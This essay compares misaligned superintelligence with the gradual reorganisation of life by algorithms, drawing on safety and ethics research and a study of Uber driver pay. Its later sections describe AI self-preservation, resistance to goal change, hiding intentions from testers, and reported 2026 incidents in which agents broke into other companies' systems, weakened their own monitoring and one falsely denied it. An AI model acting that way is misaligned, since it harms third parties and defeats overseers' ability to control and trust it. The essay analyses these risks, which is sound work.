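# Is the gradual reorganisation of human life by algorithms a safety problem distinct from misaligned superintelligence?

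## The two framings and what would make them distinct

AI safety, in the broadest sense, is the study of how artificial intelligence causes harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the field has concentrated on the possibility that people will build a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals that conflict with theirs. A rival view holds that the more pressing danger has already begun without such a machine, as people and institutions slowly reorganise work, attention and choice around software that ranks, scores and recommends. Researchers disagree about whether these are two problems or one, and about whether the slow reorganisation is a safety problem at all.

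*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a thought experiment usually credited to Marvin Minsky. Someone asks a very advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. More computing power would help, so the AI takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers and endangers humanity in the process. This harm is a side effect, which an AI causes without malice while pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about.

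A less dramatic case is an imaginary city where drivers wait where a ride-hailing app tends to send fares, shopkeepers rename their products to stay on the first page of search results, schools teach the kind of essay that marking software scores well, and newsrooms choose stories that travel on social media. The software is ordinary, and each program does roughly what its owner wanted, but nobody decided that the city as a whole should live this way. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) calls the systems through which people now deal with one another "algorithmic intermediaries". They include Uber, Amazon, search engines, email filters and the software that monitors warehouse workers. Lazar argues that they differ from a telephone line because they track the relations they mediate and adjust them in real time.

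Minsky's example belongs to classical AI safety, the research tradition concerned with advanced AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, with catastrophic effects on humanity. On this view, the central task is to ensure, before anyone builds very capable systems, that they will have the right goals or stay under control.

Algorithmic reorganisation is the continuing change in how people work, learn, choose and relate to one another as they and their institutions adapt to automated ranking, scoring, recommendation and assistance. Those who prioritise this problem say that the adaptation itself causes the harm, and that the harm can be serious even when every system works as designed.

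### The basic concepts

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers may write the instructions in full, or they may write a procedure by which the computer learns rules from data. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, films or products to show a user, out of far more than anyone could look through. It usually predicts how the user would respond to each one and puts the most promising at the top.

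The reaction the system predicts is nearly always a proxy, which is something measurable used in place of something harder to measure. A company might like to show people whatever benefits them, but it can't measure benefit directly, so it records clicks or minutes watched. If the system predicts an 8 per cent chance of a click for one article and 5 per cent for another, it ranks the first higher, even if the second would do the reader more good. Optimisation means searching for the option that scores best on a chosen measure. When that measure is a proxy, the best-scoring option can differ from the most beneficial one, and a search over more options has more chances to find cases where they differ.

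A goal-directed agent takes a series of actions over time towards an aim, with little human supervision, and can choose steps that nobody listed for it. Minsky's mathematician fits this definition, but a simple product ranking does not. The distinction is less clear in practice because some recommender systems learn by reinforcement, a training method that rewards good results, and AI companies now sell agents as assistants.

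Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what people want from it. This definition leaves open which people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers tend to diagnose failure as a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. An AI has a narrower property, intent alignment, if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. The ride-hailing app in the imagined city may be fully intent-aligned with the company and still serve the drivers badly.

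A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human interests. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People often discuss the two together, but either could occur without the other. Nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe, and a misaligned superintelligence might conceivably be stopped before it caused one.

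### Four senses of "distinct"

Researchers have long sorted these worries into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. This confusion had led people to rebut claims their opponents hadn't made. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

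Prunkl and Whittlestone were sorting research priorities. To ask whether two problems are really one, a slightly different set of questions is more useful.

| Sense | Question | Misaligned superintelligence, as its proponents describe it | Algorithmic reorganisation, as its critics describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What produces the harm? | A very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend | Many people and firms adapt to software that mostly does what its owners want |
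| Harm | What do people lose, and can they get it back? | Human life, or humanity's future, for good | Good work, attention, free choice and sound institutions; critics differ on whether the loss could become permanent |
| Timescale and warning | How fast does it come, and do early failures teach anything? | Perhaps abruptly, with no second chance | Over years, in plain view, though people get used to it |
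| Remedy | What would fix it? | Technical work on goals and control, and limits on development | Law, institutions and shared norms that change incentives |

Two problems can be distinct in one sense but not in another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in the text they were trained on. The two problems also share a remedy, since developers can filter that text, but the harms differ greatly in size. Later sections apply each of the four senses to superintelligence and algorithmic reorganisation.

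Cause is the hardest of the four to identify, because it depends on how far back one traces the chain of events. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised dividing AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it badly. Both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural risks, which arise from the incentives and surroundings that a technology creates. To identify one, they imagine changing the behaviour of a single person or firm. If the danger stays about the same, its cause is structural. The imagined city easily meets this test, because a driver who ignores the app earns less while everybody else carries on.

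Their own main example shows how a case can move from one category to another, because what looked like a technical accident had commercial pressure behind it. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

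The same may hold for superintelligence. If a single developer could remove the danger by being more careful, the problem would be an accident that better engineering could prevent. But if a dozen companies are racing and a careful one would just fall behind, the danger also has a structural cause, as in the city example. The two problems could therefore share an earlier cause, even though one ends with a machine pursuing the wrong goal and the other with ordinary adaptation.

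Harms are usually distinguished by their scope and by whether recovery is possible. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak publicly about existential risk, drew this distinction in an interview that Kasirzadeh cites. He said his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as existentially serious. He was comparing the size of the harms, which leaves open whether smaller harms can build into larger ones, as Kasirzadeh argues they can.

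Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish when a technology arrives from when it has its effects. Present-day systems could entrench inequality or weaken privacy norms for generations, so a slow problem that has already begun can have consequences as distant as any that classical AI safety considers.

The distinction would matter most to a government or a funder when choosing a remedy, but the choice of remedy follows only loosely from the other differences between the two framings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect accidents to call for more robust and interpretable systems, and structural risks to call for coordinated norms and institutions, because nobody can fix them alone. However, the Uber case called for both kinds of remedy.

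### What the word "safety" covers

Even if the two problems are distinct in every sense, whether algorithmic reorganisation is a *safety* problem would remain unsettled, because researchers disagree about what "safety" means.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in the journal *Science*. Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as a case against a narrowly technical approach. They wanted safety work to be sociotechnical, which Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* explains as treating society and technology as one system, so that a tool's safety depends on its surroundings as well as its design. Lazar and Nelson wrote that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit while harming democracy,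 rights and justice. In a passage quoted by Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, they argued that the work of making advanced AI safe has to cover threats to those values as well.

Albergotti also reported objections to the broad meaning of "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for well over a decade, wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly, because he thought different problems need different thinking. Albergotti himself compared a broad safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to police discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first and that the British government had narrowed it. Both usages are old, so history does not settle which one to use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini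 find that people have used the phrase in its catastrophic sense for as long as it has existed, alongside definitions that mention no catastrophe.

Their paper is the most careful defence of the broad sense. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems. They compare this with a Catastrophic Conception, limited mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, limited to the methods of safety engineering. Neither alternative fits what the field does. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe, and the Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophical arguments about superintelligence from which the field grew.

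Harding and Kirk-Giannini's weaker argument is that the broad definition would reduce harm more. They compare a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent with communities that rule some projects out in advance. The first does better almost by construction, but the comparison doesn't address Yudkowsky and Albergotti's doubt that a real agency or laboratory with a broad remit would rank projects by merit instead of by politics or habit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would keep its priority if it deserved it. They suspect it does not, but that is a forecast about risks and doesn't follow from a definition.

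In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from 2,783 search results and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who come to safety by other routes, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the existential predictions resist safety measures in general. The count supports their view that published safety work is broad. However, they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which favours engineering papers, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of superintelligence takes place.

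Nearly all of their eight categories of risk describe faults in a system, such as exploring dangerously, succumbing to an attack, or having the wrong specification. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda, likewise concerned unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it. Such definitions cover harms of any size, but they leave out most of what happens in the imagined city, where the software has no fault. A definition may therefore exclude algorithmic reorganisation because of what causes the harm, as well as because of how large the harm is.

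Official usage is also inconsistent. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, reports that on 1 November 2023, at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the previous edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. But it kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, two of the main concerns of those who worry about algorithmic reorganisation.

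The boundary matters in practice because researchers on either side seldom work on each other's questions. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage in substance with the other field. Algorithmic management of workers was almost exclusively a topic for ethics, and self-improving AI for safety. A language model scored the papers, with human checks, and many of those that did not engage with the other field had narrow technical subjects that gave them no reason to. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, though about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both.

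### What depends on the word and what depends on facts

Which facts are relevant depends on how "safety" is defined. Someone who reserves the word for catastrophe has to ask whether algorithmic reorganisation could end in one. Some researchers think it could, either through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement, or through an accumulation of harms that leaves society unable to absorb a shock. Someone who accepts the Safety Conception needs only evidence that ranking and recommendation harm people to call it a safety problem.

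Even that lower bar excludes some complaints. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy largely outside safety because they are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They also note that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is bad and that someone can measure it. Longer hours for less pay would meet both conditions. A preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving that person, is harder to classify because the person may be content with the new tastes. Lazar holds that people can properly exercise governing power through algorithms, given good ends, fair procedures and rightful authority. A city that governs through algorithms might lack all three and have a grave political problem that "safety" describes poorly.

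Definitions cannot settle whether the two problems have the same causes, develop in the same way or call for the same remedies. There is some evidence that disputes about AI risk depend on such questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find the premises at which opposing chains of reasoning diverged. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts and 11 per cent concerned values. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate over AI and human relationships, but the comparison rested on 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions from a single podcast, and the difference between the two debates was not statistically significant.

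## The case for putting misaligned superintelligence first

People who put superintelligence first can accept that existing software does harm, but they claim that a machine far more capable than people would pose a different and larger problem. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) called the ethics of such machines "quite distinct" from the problems of current automation. Bostrom did not count a corporation as a superintelligence, however powerful, because it is too loosely integrated to be one intellect and does many things worse than a single person can. His definition therefore excludes the firms and institutions that most concern critics of algorithmic reorganisation.

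The argument has four steps. People will build very capable systems that pursue goals. Intelligence alone will not give those systems good goals. Most goals will give a capable system reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. People will not be able to correct a system once it can outmatch them.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

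| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
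| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 5 per cent by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and admitted that he mostly discusses AI with people who already worry about it. The table still helps locate disagreements. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain would raise the original product only to about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can build systems that don't seek power, and whether people can stop the ones that do.

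### Whether people will build systems that plan

Carlsmith expected planning to be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do, and thought it might also emerge as a by-product of more sophisticated training. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, described an alternative in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Drawing on work by his colleague Eric Drexler, he suggested that the economy might come to rely on many systems that each specialise in one task, like workers on an assembly line. Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about the second premise came mainly from this possibility.

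Developers have since trained general models and sold them as agents instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI. Specialised software will stay common, but this objection is much weaker than it was in 2020.

### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

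In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is good and do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly. Similarly, a machine could plan brilliantly when its only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

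The thesis concerns which goals are possible, but the argument for danger also needs harmful goals to be likely. Some writers have argued that few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a machine's goal will probably be harmful. Garfinkel objected that this is a poor way to predict a technology. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, yet nobody expects manufacturers to build planes that way. The likelihood of harmful goals depends on whether the process that produces the machine favours harmless designs.

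In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models' goals in conversation seem vaguely human because the models learn by imitating human text.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much more pessimistic about training. They argue that training selects for AIs that pursue goals, because these do better on many tests, but that developers can't specify which goals an AI ends up with. When a model threatens a journalist, nobody can find and fix the line of code responsible, because the model consists of numbers that nobody can read. They think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values. Carlsmith adds that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. If it had long-term aims of its own, it would have reason to learn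 what testers look for and behave accordingly until they deployed it.

Salib and Goldstein concede part of this. Developers now train language models in a second phase that rewards correct answers to hard problems instead of resemblance to human writing. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar way and found strategies that seemed alien to people. Such training might change the goals that a model acquired by imitation.

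The orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to rely on intelligence to make a machine benevolent, but it can't show that a harmful goal is nearly certain. How likely a harmful goal is depends on training, and current methods combine one phase that favours human-like goals with another that may not.

### From a broken vase to a planet of paperclips

Even a harmless-looking goal can have side effects, as in Minsky's example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the best-known account of them, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designer rewards it only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it would take longer and earn no extra reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall,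 and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

An agent whose goal covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to everything else, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. For example, a robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly would knock over a vase in its path to save one second, however much the vase is worth to its owner.

Side effects like this already happen in homes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes how a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper also notes that a side effect does not prove that a system has the wrong goal, because the goal may match what the user wants while the system's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete.

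Bostrom's paperclip example, from his 2003 paper, describes the same indifference in a machine with far more options. A well-meaning team gives a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The office robot can break only what is within its reach, and someone can pick it up and switch it off, whereas the superintelligence can reach everything and could prevent anyone from interfering.

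Setting a modest goal would not necessarily help. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

Amodei and colleagues thought they could make their point without invoking superintelligence, and they warned that extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They suggested several ways to penalise disruption and acknowledged difficulties with each. They also judged that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm compared with machines that control things directly. By that standard, most of the software in the imagined city would be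 fairly safe, but critics of algorithmic reorganisation dispute this.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

A machine that wants paperclips and one that wants digits of pi have different ends, but many of the same means would serve both. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and named five such means:

- self-preservation, since a machine that no longer exists can't pursue its goal;
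- keeping its goal unchanged, since a machine with a different goal would stop working towards the present one;
- improving its own reasoning;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources, such as energy, materials and computing power.

None of this requires the machine to be hostile or to fear death. It would treat survival only as a means to its goals.

Carlsmith uses the example of an electrical grid to show why power-seeking matters more than ordinary malfunction. Suppose an AI with a faulty objective sends power to only one of two towns during a storm. People may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the fault. If the AI also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it, the engineers would have to fix the fault while the AI worked against them. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents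 to play hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the others, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This shows that training can produce resource-gathering without rewarding it directly, but the game was simple, and it is unclear how much the agents planned.

An obvious objection is that most people pursue their goals without trying to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that power usually takes them a lot of effort to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a fair reply, but it means that power-seeking depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its goals. Bostrom similarly conceded that an agent may find expansion not worth the effort if it lacks easy ways to acquire resources or has rivals of similar strength.

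Salib and Goldstein summarise a 2024 paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in the thesis but thought it fell far short of making catastrophe the default outcome. Carlsmith also treats the thesis as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Developers will train systems against any power-seeking they can observe, and this training might work even on a system whose goals are otherwise flawed. The thesis is most convincing for a machine that has no serious rivals, so it depends heavily on the last step of the argument.

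### Whether people could correct a failure

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI can defeat humanity and the time after. In a passage that Steven Adler quotes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineers can test their ideas only before this point, while the AI is too weak to resist changes to its goals. After it, the ideas have to work "on the first try", because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They compare the contest to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program no human can beat.

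Engineers have handled other dangerous technologies without such a deadline. Carlsmith explains the difference by contrasting AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with conflicting goals might hide its intentions, copy itself or interfere with the people investigating it.

Garfinkel mainly objects to the assumption that this point would arrive suddenly. He told Lempel and colleagues that the classic arguments often assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world for years and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a system as capable as a human, which soon becomes far more capable. He thought it more plausible that AI would take over more tasks each year, so the first system able to do everything a person can would enter a world already full of powerful AI. If such systems had deep flaws,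 people would probably see smaller failures first and have time to respond.

Carlsmith accepts that progress may be gradual but argues that this wouldn't remove the danger. People might respond to early failures with superficial fixes, such as penalising a system for lying, which may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems could also produce fewer warning signs, because they would be better at predicting what people will notice. And even if careful developers understood the problem, less careful ones might continue for profit or advantage. But Carlsmith also notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that societies have largely refrained from cloning humans. This is partly why he gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40 per cent.

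Garfinkel's objection weakens the idea of a single first try more than it weakens the argument as a whole. If capabilities grow step by step, developers get many attempts, and each generation of systems provides evidence about the next. But that evidence is useful only if methods that control weaker systems also work on stronger ones, and gradual progress does not guarantee this.

### Why its proponents put this problem first

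People usually make technology safer through trial and error, as engineers did with planes by studying crashes. Carlsmith argues that this can't work in the same way when one error could be final. He compares advanced AI to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. A laboratory storing that virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though nobody requires this of a bridge.

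On this view, misaligned superintelligence should come first because slower harms leave people able to respond. A society that has damaged its schools or its news media still has voters, courts and later generations who can repair them. If humanity loses control of its future, nobody will be able to repair the damage. Someone can therefore accept that recommender systems are doing serious harm today and still want the most urgent effort to go into superintelligence.

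Another reason to put misalignment first is that getting a superintelligence's goals right would improve the prospects for everything else. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that he found it hard to think of any problem, including disease and poverty, that a well-designed superintelligence could not solve or at least help with. He concluded that people should build one as soon as they could, with great care, partly because it could reduce other risks. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody should build one. Agreeing that misalignment is the most important worry therefore doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence quickly or not build it.

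The least secure premise of the priority argument is that slow harms leave enough time to respond. Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of an ignored warning to show that people might ignore warnings about AI too. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. But climate change is a slow harm, so the example also suggests that having decades to respond does not ensure a response. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might create a "false utopia", which seems desirable although people have irreversibly lost things essential to a good life. A loss can therefore be permanent even if nobody notices a disaster, and the priority argument needs a separate reason to think that ordinary social change could not produce such a loss.

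### How distant the risk looks in late 2026

Critics have often described superintelligence as a danger at some uncertain point in the future. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that many people now expect this level of ability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), within a decade.

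Some prominent forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of a weaker version of AGI by the end of 2027 at about two in three, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the technology, so their forecasts should be treated with caution. However, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared a year and a half of predictions with events and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Independent AI experts had expected too little progress, and the general public and forecasters with strong records had done even worse.

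The time between AGI and superintelligence depends largely on how far AI can speed up its own development. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

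The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

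METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, less than a year away. That goes well beyond what METR measured. A doubled pace is far less abrupt than the overnight jump that Garfinkel doubted, and AI had already spread through much of the economy before the pace doubled, as he expected. But the faster pace leaves people less time to learn from smaller failures, and that time was the main comfort in his account.

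Salib and Goldstein had raised another doubt about self-improvement. An AI might hesitate to create a more capable successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. This doubt barely applies to what METR observed, because the people at Anthropic are directing the work and do not need the AI to want a successor.

Warning signs may also become harder to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The date of superintelligence is uncertain, and it may never arrive,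 but a government planning for the next ten years can no longer assume that it won't arrive in that time.

### What the OpenAI agent incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved and worked together. Hundreds had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were being scored in the test. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described two in which agents took routine instructions as permission and weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having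 done so.

These cases suggest that instrumental convergence is more than a philosopher's construction. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company or weaken supervision, but doing so apparently helped them with their assigned tasks. The attack on Hugging Face also resembles the vase example, because the objective left out another company's security.

These reports are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Finding out how a test is scored is a narrow aim, and nothing in them indicates that the agents had lasting goals of their own or sought power beyond the task. People found out what had happened, and the agents could not stop them from investigating, though disclosure was not always prompt. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal in June and that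 the government did not hear of it until September.

Garfinkel predicted that smaller failures would come before any catastrophic one, and these are failures of that kind. Carlsmith worried about what follows them. Learning from failure is working if OpenAI's corrections also hold in more capable models, including when those models have no sign that anyone is watching. If the misbehaviour disappears only in tests, OpenAI will have trained its models to avoid getting caught.

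## The case that algorithms reorganising life today are the main safety problem

People who see algorithmic reorganisation as the main safety problem start from software that companies and governments already use, whereas superintelligence has not been built yet. The process they describe can happen without a superhuman system and without anyone intending the result.

### The feedback loop

The process is a loop with five steps:

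1. Software records what people do, such as which offers they accept or how long they watch a video.
2. It uses the records to predict how people will respond to something new.
3. It allocates content, pay or services according to the prediction.
4. People and institutions adapt to what they receive.
5. Their adapted behaviour becomes the data for the next round.

Suppose a ride-hailing company in the imagined city charges passengers £16 for a trip and keeps whatever it doesn't pay the driver. Its software estimates how likely drivers are to accept each possible offer, then picks the offer with the highest expected margin, which is the amount the company would keep multiplied by the chance that a driver accepts. The figures below are invented.

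| Offer to driver | Company keeps | Chance of acceptance at first | Expected margin at first | Chance of acceptance later | Expected margin later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | £4 | 90% | £3.60 | 95% | £3.80 |
| £9 | £7 | 80% | £5.60 | 90% | £6.30 |
| £8 | £8 | 65% | £5.20 | 80% | £6.40 |

The software first offers drivers £9. They find that refusing an offer usually means a longer unpaid wait, so they start accepting more low offers. Once the records include this new behaviour, £8 becomes the most profitable offer. A spreadsheet could do this calculation, and nobody at the company has to decide that drivers should earn less.

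The loop could also raise pay. If the drivers had left for a competitor, acceptance would have fallen and the best offer might have risen. Whether pay rises or falls depends on what the software maximises and what other work people can get.

Institutions adapt too. Once the city's newsrooms choose stories to suit social media, the ranking software bases its next predictions on news that its earlier rankings helped shape.

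### How Uber sets drivers' pay

Uber originally charged British passengers by distance and time and took a fixed share of the fare, first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to drivers across the UK by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on place, time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

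*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened next. The researchers worked with 258 drivers who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
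| Driver's pay per hour, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They account for inflation but not for the cost of fuel, insurance or repairs. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

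Hourly pay fell by 3 per cent if only time on a job counts, and by 14 per cent if waiting counts too. Dividing one pay figure by the other suggests that drivers had a job for about 60 per cent of their time on the app before the change and 53 per cent after it. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from longer waits. Drivers blamed the recruitment of new drivers. Having one more driver waiting helps passengers get a car quickly and costs Uber very little, because Uber doesn't pay for that time.

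Uber has said that its average share remained at 25 per cent, and the mean in the study supports this. But its share varied widely between trips. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

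The researchers also saw drivers adapting. One driver said that drivers who have just rejected two offers start to wonder whether the system is ignoring them, and take the next job whether or not it suits them. Others asked passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned the question.

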